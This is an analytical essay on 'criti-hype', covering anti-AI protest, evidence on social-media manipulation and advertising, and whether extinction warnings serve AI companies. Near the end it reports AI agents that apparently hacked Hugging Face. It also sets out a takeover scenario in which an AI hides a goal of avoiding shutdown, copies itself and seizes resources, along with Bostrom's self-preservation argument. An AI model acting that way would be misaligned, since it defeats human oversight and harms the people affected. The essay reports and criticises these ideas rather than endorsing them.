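Luccioni and LaCroix's best example of the harm is a remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. In a 2026 interview, he said that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years' time, but that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate modelling, materials science and monitoring wildlife are mainly small predictive ones, while large language models are driving the construction of data centres. Calling both "AI" lets people cite the usefulness of the small programs to excuse the energy consumption of the large ones. The distinction is now somewhat less clear, since language models can write specialised scientific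 software. Huang's remark is an example of reification but not of criti-hype, because he was recommending AI.

A vague word can still be politically powerful. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, in *Creating certainty where there is none*, treat AI as a "mobilising political concept" in the statements of influential technology commentators. Luccioni and LaCroix similarly observe that the label gives prestige and authority to whatever it is applied to, even when its meaning is unclear. The vagueness may also help opponents of AI, who can unite an illustrator, a warehouse worker and someone living beside a data centre without first agreeing on a definition.

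### Does protest against AI help AI companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix then argue that opponents of AI strengthen the companies they oppose. They think fear of AI follows Cohen's pattern, but with the roles reversed. In a classic panic, outsiders denounce a marginal group. Here, the alarm comes mainly from the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the folk devil is an imaginary, superhuman version of the software these companies sell.

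On this account, the alarm helps companies sell AI, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be extremely powerful. Companies can warn of disaster while asking for enormous investment, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight so that they can build the technology before China does. Expensive safety rules may keep smaller competitors out of the market. The public discusses whether a future system might escape human control and pays less attention to strained power grids, water use, working conditions and copyright. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, protesters who attack "AI" as a single, increasingly independent agent confirm the companies' description of it and so unintentionally amplify the hype.

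If this is right, much protest against AI is criti-hype. The argument about the word "AI" is strong, and the paper illustrates the confusion with an attack on Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, where vandals left the slogan "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls. Confusion about the target could also lead to bad policy. Tech Policy Press describes extreme opponents who regard reform as submission and want to abolish all AI. Taken literally, that demand would cover the small, efficient models that Luccioni and LaCroix mention as tools for detecting breast cancer.

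The claim about who feeds the panic is weaker. Company leaders do issue warnings, but so do scientists outside the companies, and the paper itself mentions open letters signed by thousands of researchers and policymakers. Of the six headlines it lists to show how prominent catastrophe has become in the media, only two name a company or its chief executive. The industry could still have influenced the other four, but one would have to trace that influence in each case.

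The paper also treats some AI capabilities as more doubtful than they are. It cites a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer. The study carefully measured the tools of the time, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code. Protesters are not exaggerating when they say that AI can replace a good deal of programming work, even though the companies say it too.

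#### What slogans claim

Many slogans express hostility to AI without making any claim about its capabilities. Luccioni and LaCroix reproduce photographs of graffiti from Montréal, much of which reads simply "FUCK AI". A person could write that because they think AI is too powerful, because they think it is useless, or because a landlord's chatbot hasn't helped them get a repair. Someone can also write "AI DIE" without believing that AI is alive, just as people write "death to capitalism" without believing that capitalism is alive.

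Other slogans in the same collection do make claims. One sticker reads, in French, "AI is a false solution", which contradicts the companies' advertising. Another slogan contrasts artificial intelligence with "very real surveillance". It correctly implies that some AI systems are used to watch people, without indicating how well they work.

The placards with killer robots fit the argument best, since they show a machine with frightening powers. But some of the robots resemble the Terminator, from the 1984 film, so the protesters may have got the idea from Hollywood rather than from the technology's boosters. To call a placard criti-hype, one would have to show that the protester was responding to something a company had said.

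A slogan can reify AI without exaggerating its abilities. Luccioni and LaCroix tend to treat these as the same mistake, but the remedies differ. A protester who has reified AI should name the company and the product, while one who has exaggerated its abilities should check what the product can do.

#### What blocked data centres do

Some protests clearly harm the industry. By the autumn of 2026, San Francisco had passed a moratorium on data centres, New York had launched a statewide one on the largest new centres, and Thailand had put 49 projects on hold. A company that cannot build a data centre has less computing power to sell, regardless of what the protesters claimed.

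Opponents of a data centre don't need to believe that AI is powerful either. Someone worried about water or the electricity grid could make the same complaint about an aluminium smelter. Luccioni and LaCroix partly accept this. They describe the campaigns for moratoria, along with strikes and copyright lawsuits, as "a direct political reaction" to material problems, and call the anxieties behind the panic genuine and justified. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that public protest amplifies hype, unless the claim applies only to protests about autonomous or superhuman AI.

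A blocked project might still help companies with data centres already running, since they could charge more if their rivals were unable to build. But they would profit from the shortage, not from a belief that AI is all-powerful. To support the stronger claim, Luccioni and LaCroix would need cases in which protests led investors, customers or officials to think more highly of a company's technology, and they offer none.

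#### Agents and responsibility

Luccioni and LaCroix also worry that describing machines as independent lets companies avoid blame. In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" agents presented a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of its software. They would prefer to examine the incident under the ordinary rules on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility.

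Their preference is sensible, but it is compatible with accepting that the agents acted without instructions. If a dog bites a postman unprompted, its owner may still have to pay. Critics can likewise describe accurately how much an AI system does by itself and then ask who built it, who released it and who should have stopped it.

### Overlap with the four conditions

Nordmann's "if and then" is the error closest to criti-hype. It differs only in that the critic need not borrow claims from the technology's promoters. A wishful worry need not meet any of the conditions for criti-hype, though in Kelly's version the worry usually starts from an inventor's promise.

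| Notion | Borrowed from boosters? | Unchecked? | Exaggerated? | Stronger when repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wishful worry | Not in Brock's sense; usually in Kelly's | Not necessarily | Only if the worrier presents the problem as near or certain | Not necessarily |
| "If and then" | Often, but not necessarily | Yes, it skips the question of whether the "if" can come true | Yes, a possibility becomes a certainty | Yes, according to Nordmann |
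| Moral panic | Not necessarily | Usually | Yes, but the exaggeration may concern the harm and not the capability | Yes, through media coverage and official warnings |
| Reification | Not necessarily | Usually, because people take AI's unity for granted | It overstates unity and independence, but not always ability | Yes, according to Suchman |

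## Claims that social media controls minds

Shoshana Zuboff, one of the critics Vinsel accused of criti-hype, wrote about search engines and social media. Between about 2018 and 2020, a book, a film and a political scandal persuaded many people that companies like Google and Facebook knew their users well enough to steer them. Researchers have since run large experiments on feeds and targeted advertising, so this claim is easier to check than most.

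### The claim and Doctorow's reply

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard, argued that internet companies collect far more data about people than they need to run their services. The companies use the data to predict what people will do and sell the predictions to advertisers. Since the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, Zuboff expected companies to increasingly nudge people towards profitable actions without their noticing.

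The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) brought a similar message to a much larger audience. Former employees of technology companies describe how the platforms compete for attention, and an actor plays the algorithms behind a teenager's feed, deciding what to show the boy next. (This is a vivid case of reification.)

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, seemed to prove that such control already existed. In 2018 newspapers, helped by former employee Christopher Wylie, reported that the firm had acquired Facebook data on tens of millions of people and used it to build personality profiles of voters. The data came from a quiz app by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected information about their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all.

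Cory Doctorow answered Zuboff in a short book, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, and summarised the argument in a thread that Boing Boing (2020) republished. Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm about the power of technology companies, but thinks she is "giving Big Tech far too much credit". He does not believe that the companies built "a mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners" or that Cambridge Analytica then hijacked it to spread racism. His reason, according to the Machines Like Us podcast episode *Cory Doctorow on the True Dangers of Surveillance Capitalism*, is that the powers of manipulation that companies peddle to advertisers are essentially an illusion. More recently, Doctorow has accused Mark Zuckerberg of "flogging" this mind-control ray to investors, as Belshaw reports in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*.

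A company that sells advertising wants its customers to believe that advertising changes what people do. Doctorow argues that critics who call this influence sinister are still endorsing the company's claim that its advertising works.

Doctorow traces the companies' power to monopoly instead. If a dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because they look nowhere else. Apple alone decides which apps can run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected users' privacy. But misleading people through a dominant search engine also influences what they think, so Doctorow and Zuboff disagree mainly about where companies' influence comes from. This matters for policy because breaking up a monopoly would reduce power that comes from dominance but would do little about a technique that any company with enough data could use.

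To find out whether the companies' claims are exaggerated, one has to look at what feeds and advertisements do to people.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In January 2012 Facebook altered the News Feed, its stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people. The experiment, reported in Kramer, Guillory and Hancock's *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), tested whether people catch emotions from posts not addressed to them. For one week, software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some posts containing negative words from another. For control groups, a similar share of posts were hidden at random. The researchers then used software to count the emotional words in users' own posts.

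Users who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per 10,000 words they wrote. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, on a similar scale. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, a more noticeable change.

Researchers often express such results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The largest emotional effects in the experiment had a *d* of 0.02. Suppose 1,000 users are scored on how positive their posts are, and the scores follow a bell curve, with 500 users above the midpoint and 500 below. If every score drops by 0.02 standard deviations, about 8 users fall from above the original midpoint to below it. Those 8 were almost at the midpoint already, so even they have hardly changed. With the smallest effect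 in the experiment, a *d* of 0.001, fewer than one user in 1,000 would cross.

Kramer and colleagues acknowledged that the effects were small, but argued that they mattered on a site as large as Facebook. By their estimate, even a *d* of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They had also changed the feed only slightly and for just a week. Still, they measured words rather than feelings, and someone may write more gloomily to match other people's posts without being sadder. The researchers replied that imitation alone could not explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words.

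Many people objected to the experiment itself. Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. This concern would apply even if the experiment had not affected anyone's mood.

### Advertising matched to personality

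*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported much larger effects, at least in percentages. Facebook did not let advertisers choose users by personality, so the researchers used Likes as a substitute. People who liked "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverted. In the largest of three experiments, the researchers showed about 3.1 million women ads for a British beauty retailer, some designed for extraverts and others for introverts. Women whose ad matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women whose ad did not.

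The whole campaign led to 390 purchases. Matching ads led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached and mismatched ads to about 10, a difference of about one sale for every 19,000 women. Matching made no difference to how many women clicked on the ads.

The retailer would still have been pleased. Each sale cost about £8 in advertising when the ads matched and between £10 and £16 when they didn't, and that cost decides whether a campaign makes money. "50% more purchases" is therefore an honest figure to give an advertiser, but it misleads a public frightened of mind control, because over 99.9% of the women bought nothing, whichever ad they saw.

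The other two experiments promoted a crossword app and a puzzle game. The game company's standard ad began "Ready? FIRE!", while the version for its mostly introverted audience began "Phew! Hard day?" Tailored ads led to more installations of both products. The researchers thought they had probably underestimated what targeting could do, because they had judged each person by a single Like, whereas advertisers may have years of data. In Columbia Business School's *Just one click can reveal your most basic motivations*, they said that psychological mass persuasion "isn't science fiction" and would become more effective with time. Academics can also hype a technology while calling for its regulation, as these researchers did.

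Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson challenged the experiments in a 2018 reply. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's software selected which members of an audience saw each ad, favoring those likely to respond. The matching and mismatched ads may therefore have reached different kinds of women, who might have bought different amounts whichever ad they saw. Only random assignment of individual users would rule this out.

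*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) used 15 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook to test statistical methods that estimate the effect of ads without randomisation. The methods overestimated how well the ads worked. In half of the experiments, every method misjudged the percentage increase in purchases by a factor of three.

Personality matching may nevertheless work to some extent, although matched ads can be more persuasive than other ads and still not persuade most people. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain, and found that ads matched to people's personalities kept an advantage even when a pop-up warned of the targeting.

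### What Cambridge Analytica had

Cambridge Analytica's marketing promised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, seized the firm's computers and reviewed 700 terabytes of material. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the claim may have been exaggerated. In its incomplete list of the firm's datasets for September 2015, even a person who appeared in every dataset would have had only about 4,100 data points, and the largest dataset covered only 100 million people.

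The firm's methods were also ordinary. Its analysts mostly downloaded free, widely used machine-learning software and tried different settings until the predictions improved. The ICO found no proprietary technology in their work. Their models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the firm's leaders were telling the public. This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, since the people who built the profiles trusted them less than many journalists did.

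The ICO's letter cannot show that the advertising failed, because the ICO investigated how the firm handled data, not how people voted. The firm received Kogan's data on about 30 million American voters. The ICO thought the data was probably meant for targeted political advertising, but could not determine whether the firm had used it in any particular part of a campaign.

Supporters of Brexit seized on another finding, that the firm had played no part in the 2016 referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Byline Times (2020) complained that they presented the letter, which was limited in scope, as clearing everyone of wrongdoing. The letter did not do that, and the firm had mishandled people's data whether or not it could read their minds. Facebook had paid a £500,000 penalty, a court had convicted the firm's parent company of ignoring an enforcement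 notice, and its director, Alexander Nix, was banned from running a company for seven years.

Some of the firm's data came from brokers, companies that collect records of people's browsing and purchases and sell them to advertisers. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, checked such data against what survey panel members had said about themselves. On average, brokers identified gender correctly 42.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Only 24.4% of the people they labelled as men aged 25 to 54 fitted that description, a slightly smaller share than in a random sample of internet users.

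The brokers did better on interests. Of the people they listed as interested in fitness, 82.1% were, compared with 48% of the population. When Neumann and colleagues ran a campaign through six advertising platforms, which choose both the data and the websites, 59% of the ads reached men aged 25 to 54, more than twice the rate expected by chance. Such targeting helps advertisers waste less money, but it falls far short of revealing someone's secret fears.

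But the study does not show that Facebook's own data is poor. In the campaign test, the researchers relied on Facebook data, through the ratings company Nielsen, to check who had seen the ads. A platform has less to guess when its users tell it their age and sex. Neumann and Tucker's *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective* later found that advertisers and publishers reached people who make decisions about IT better by using their own demographic data, or the subject of the web page, than by using segments from brokers.

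### Advertising and elections

An advertisement that reaches the right voter may still fail to persuade them. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a sample of Americans to watch campaign ads or an ad for car insurance, then asked how they felt about the candidates and how they intended to vote.

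The ads moved opinions of the candidates by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from chance. The margin of error allows for an effect of about 2 percentage points, but not for a wholesale change in how people intended to vote.

A small average effect could hide large effects on particular people. Coppock and colleagues found that effects varied little between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between battleground states and others, or between attack ads and positive ones. However, they showed ordinary campaign videos in a survey, not personalised messages in a feed, and they did not sort people by personality. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight errors in the paper, none of which affects its conclusions.

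Field experiments come closer to a real campaign. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised where ads ran, showed them more than 1.1 million times, and measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct. The effect was again small, and the estimate was reasonably precise.

Academics also worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, on randomised trials around the 2020 US election. In one, volunteers saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in political polarisation. This is evidence against the idea that the algorithm had been maintaining users' opinions, though a trial lasting months cannot show how years of ranked feeds have affected politics. Meta's involvement also limited how much control the academics had.

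#### Ads that discouraged voting

The best evidence that targeted ads can do serious political damage comes from *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited about 13,500 Americans to install software that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. They identified 59,771 Facebook ads that urged people not to vote, deceived them about voting, promoted third-party candidates, or attacked the candidate the viewer would probably have supported. They then looked up whether each participant had voted.

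After adjusting for 35 differences between the groups, they found a turnout of 65.9% among people who had seen such ads and 67.8% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 points. The effect size (*d*) was 0.059, three times the largest effect in Facebook's emotion experiment but still small. The ads went disproportionately to non-white voters in majority-minority counties of battleground states. In that group, the estimated drop in turnout was 17.3 points.

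The study used real ads and official voting records, and its results held up in a check against turnout in 2012, before the ads ran. But the ads weren't randomly assigned, and Gordon's work shows that statistical adjustment can produce badly wrong estimates of the effects of Facebook advertising. The turnout gap was also no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues compared the exposed group with people who had seen only other political ads, or with people who had seen no political ads. The 17.3-point estimate is imprecise, and it is larger than that year's turnout gap between white and non-white Americans, which was about 12 points.

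Kim and colleagues also say that the average effect amounts to about 4.7 million lost votes. That is 1.86% of roughly 250 million people, about the whole voting-age population, so the figure would be right only if every adult in the country saw the ads.

Even if the ads worked, they did not require a psychological breakthrough. One Russian ad, presented as the work of an African American group, told readers not to vote. Its buyers targeted it using Facebook's ready-made interest categories, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." In a separate case, a man in Florida impersonated Hillary Clinton's campaign and falsely told people they could vote from home, so anyone who believed him lost their vote.

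Converting the results to people per thousand allows a rough comparison, although a word in a post, a purchase and a vote are very different outcomes.

| Study | What people saw | Difference per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | Fewer positive posts for a week | About 8 cross the midpoint for positive words |
| Matz and colleagues | Beauty ads matched to personality | 0.05 extra purchases |
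| Matz and colleagues | Crossword ads matched to personality | 1.5 extra installations |
| Coppock and colleagues | Presidential campaign ads | 7 intended votes, possibly by chance |
| Kim and colleagues | Ads discouraging voting | 19 fewer voters, without random assignment |

None of these researchers tested chatbots, which can answer a person's objections and need evidence of their own.

### Harm without mind control

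Critics of the platforms can accept all these numbers and still object to what the companies do. Doctorow himself calls surveillance capitalism "a real, serious, urgent problem", partly because the "vast, nonconsensual dossiers" that companies compile can be used to compromise people who oppose those in power. One true and embarrassing fact is enough for blackmail, even without a theory of personality. The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a position between the two writers. On whether to blame surveillance or monopoly, he writes in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), "I think it's both".

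Collecting the data can also do harm by itself. The ICO found information that appeared to come from Kogan and Cambridge Analytica stored in several places, including personal Gmail accounts, with little thought for security. Most of the people in those files had never opened the quiz, and they had lost control of their information before anyone tried to persuade them.

Small effects on millions of people can matter too. Donald Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 0.27% of the vote, and a campaign could in principle decide an election that close without noticeably affecting anyone. But both sides advertise, which cancels out some of the effect, and persuasion fades quickly.

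A platform that took sides would be harder to counter. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook showed some American users an election-day banner with a link to look up polling places and the names of friends who had already voted. The experiment tested turnout and was not partisan. But suppose a similar banner brings 2 extra people in every thousand to the polls, and a platform shows it only to 10 million supporters of one party. That party gains 20,000 votes, and its opponents may never learn why. This danger supports Doctorow's diagnosis because it comes from a company's size and secrecy, but it also supports Zuboff's because the company has to know which party each user favors.

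### Applying the four conditions

The coverage of Cambridge Analytica contains the clearest criti-hype. The firm boasted of its data and its influence, and articles that said it could swing elections by exploiting voters' personalities repeated the boast as a warning. Reporters could not inspect its servers, but they could have asked for evidence that the profiles worked. The ICO's findings and the advertising experiments indicate that the claim was exaggerated. Articles that relied on Wylie's inside knowledge are less clear-cut. Reports that the firm had obtained data on millions of people who never used the quiz were accurate, so they were not criti-hype.

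Zuboff's book is a harder case because she looked for evidence beyond advertisements, including Facebook's own experiments, such as the one on emotions. Much of her argument also concerns what companies are trying to do and how they make money, which small effects do not refute. But the experiments are strong evidence against the claim that companies can already steer people reliably. Doctorow's "mind-control ray" fairly describes the strongest version of Zuboff's thesis but not the whole book. CJR's *How can we fight back against surveillance capitalism* (2020) notes that the companies' algorithms remain opaque to users and regulators, which makes such claims hard to check.

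*The Social Dilemma* exaggerates most in its dramatised scenes, where algorithms steer a teenage boy with a precision that no experiment has found. Some of the film's interviewees had inside knowledge, so the charge of criti-hype is stronger against the reviewers and campaigners who treated these scenes as an accurate description of how feeds work.

The condition that repetition strengthens the claim is only partly met in all three cases. The book, the film and the scandal spread the idea that data gives companies control over people, but neither Doctorow nor Vinsel has shown that the critics' alarm led advertisers to spend more or investors to pay more for shares. Cambridge Analytica went out of business during the publicity. If anyone profited from its reputation, it was other companies selling similar services.

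A campaigner who repeated the figure of 4.7 million lost votes would also be exaggerating, but would not be spreading criti-hype, because the number came from academics trying to expose the ads.

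## The argument that extinction warnings are criti-hype

Critics have called extinction warnings hype since the spring of 2023. Researchers can test whether an advertisement wins votes by showing it to some people and not others, but nobody can run such an experiment on extinction. Arguments about the warnings therefore focus on who is giving them and where the idea came from.

### The pause letter and its critics

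In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Besides Musk, the signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping. The letter asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and risk losing control of civilization.

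The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, to support its statement that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. The paper's title refers to the idea that language models string together likely words without understanding them. The paper warns against inflated claims about AI, and Gebru objected that the letter's writers "basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper". Bender called the letter a "hot mess" and said that the risks had never been about AI being "too powerful", according to the Mail & Guardian. Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". The four researchers then replied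 jointly that the harms of "so-called AI" follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

Their point about responsibility still holds, but Bender's remark about power now looks wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were dangerous because they were good at hacking.

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accused the letter of criti-hype. They compared each danger in the letter with an existing problem. The letter warned of floods of deliberate propaganda, but people were already relying on chatbot answers that contained accidental errors. CNET, for example, had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles drafted by software. The letter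 also warned of AI taking every job, but image generators were already using artists' work without payment. Its last warning was about losing control of civilization, while chatbots were already leaking confidential data.

Narayanan and Kapoor used the word "criti-hype" more specifically, to describe the letter's use of OpenAI's own GPT-4 paper as proof that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Much of the excitement about GPT-4 came from its results in human exams, such as the bar exam, and they argued that such tests reveal little about usefulness in the real world. The accusation is well made because it identifies a capability claim, the booster who made it, the critics who repeated it and the weakness in the evidence. AI's enormous improvement since then does not excuse the letter's claim, because the evidence was thin in March 2023.

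Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) shows that the letter also quoted an OpenAI statement that independent review might be important "at some point", and answered "That point is now". Holding a company to its own words about policy doesn't exaggerate what its products can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not extend the charge to every worry about the distant future, and they acknowledged a need to think about AI's long-term impact. Narayanan called the questions in the letter "ridiculous", but also tweeted that these were "valid long-term concerns" which people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms, according to Techdirt. Like Brock's criticism of wishful worries, this is a complaint about priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor also correctly expected new capabilities and risks to arise from connecting language models to other software, which is how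 today's agents are built.

### From the extinction statement to Seymour

Two months later the heads of the companies joined in. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Goudarzi (2023) reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it.

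Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" and said they were bluffing. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, replied that many AI researchers had held these fears privately and that the statement was a "coming out". He thought it reckless either to ignore present harms or to consider only those.

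Other critics worried more about what the statement left out. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called on regulators to rely on research into actual harms, such as wrongful arrests, instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks".

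The charge was common by 2026. A New Republic article from that May, preserved on QOSHE, was headlined *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026). Newport's *Dear AI Companies* imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers existed. The comparison is a good criticism of how the AI companies behave, since Ford would have to recall the trucks. But it doesn't suggest that AI is safe, since nobody who heard Ford's announcement would conclude that the trucks were.

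Then, in early September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on how to train models. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, though not fake, and said that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Hubinger agreed publicly the next day, gave his estimate of the risk, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that the company's more senior employees were more concerned.

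Others had said similar things to much smaller audiences. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's "nearly identical" post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, according to Fortune (2026).

Richard Seymour's article appeared in Jacobin the following week. He first explains how believers think an AI system might kill everyone. During training it picks up a goal that nobody intended, such as avoiding being switched off. It conceals this goal until it is strong enough to act, then copies itself elsewhere and gains control of laboratories, weapons or money. Seymour calls the story a fantasy and argues that it helps the industry justify building the thing it fears. Because he sets the theory out, he is a partial exception to the complaint in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that the left has refused to engage seriously with AI.

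No single critic states the whole argument, but together their objections amount to this:

1. Extinction warnings presuppose that AI has, or will have, extraordinary abilities.
2. That picture of AI comes from the companies selling it.
3. The evidence does not support the picture.
4. Repeating the picture serves those companies.

The critics conclude from these claims that an extinction warning works as advertising, even if the speaker means it as a warning. The claim that repetition serves the companies needs separate evidence, because it depends on what investors, customers and legislators do. The other three claims are about the warnings themselves.

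### What the warnings presuppose

Most extinction warnings do assume extraordinary abilities, but in a future system. An AI that takes over against determined resistance would have to outwit a great many people. The 2023 extinction statement makes no claim about what any existing product can do, and a person could have signed it while thinking ChatGPT useless. The pause letter differs because it combines a forecast about nonhuman minds with a claim about "contemporary" systems. Coxon also wrote about the future, but a near one: "These will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*.

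Some routes to catastrophe require much less capable AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists people using AI to design biological weapons separately from machines that escape control. A tool could help someone design such a weapon without having plans of its own or outthinking all of humanity. A Nature editorial quoted by the AI Now Institute points to another danger, an arms race in AI-powered military technology that raises the risk of catastrophic conflict. Software that controls weapons could start a war by working badly, and a warning about that does not exaggerate the software's abilities.

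The argument is therefore strongest against warnings about superintelligence, which are the kind Coxon and Hubinger gave.

### Where the picture came from

People were predicting that machines would take over long before anyone could sell AI. In 1951, four years before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, the mathematician Alan Turing gave a lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He said that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip our "feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control.

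In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the mechanism now called recursive self-improvement. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

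In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what happens if it isn't docile. He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not have humane aims. He also argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since both would help it reach that goal. Seymour's account of the theory starts with Bostrom.

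Founders of AI companies encountered these ideas early. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines before co-founding DeepMind in 2010, and the next year he named AI as his number one risk for the century. Musk recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman praised it and said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI that December. Altman later credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, then as now one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, with helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

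Seymour himself cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* for Musk's early warnings that AI could make humanity extinct, and writes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. But if these fears helped to create OpenAI, its marketing cannot have been their source. The founders seem instead to have taken their picture of AI from people who were frightened of it.

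But this history does not make the warners independent of all boosters. Good opens his 1965 paper by saying that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky, as a young man, wanted to bring superintelligence about and expected it to fill the stars "with fun and wonder". Hope and fear about AI developed together, sometimes in the same person. A critic could argue that today's boosters and warners both inherited a picture of AI that nobody had checked, which would be a serious fault but a different one from copying a press release.

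The age of an idea isn't evidence for it either. Turing, writing in 1951, and Good were both guessing, because they had no superhuman machines to study.

The source of each claim also has to be judged separately. The general idea of superintelligence is older than the companies, but "human-competitive at general tasks" came from a citation of OpenAI's paper. Many people who repeat the warnings today have never read Bostrom. A senator or columnist who first heard of extinction risk from Hubinger's post got the idea from an AI company's employee, and so meets that condition for criti-hype even though Hubinger may not.

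### What outsiders have measured

In 2023 critics could reasonably complain that AI companies were evaluating their own systems. Outside testers have since measured a good deal of what AI can do.

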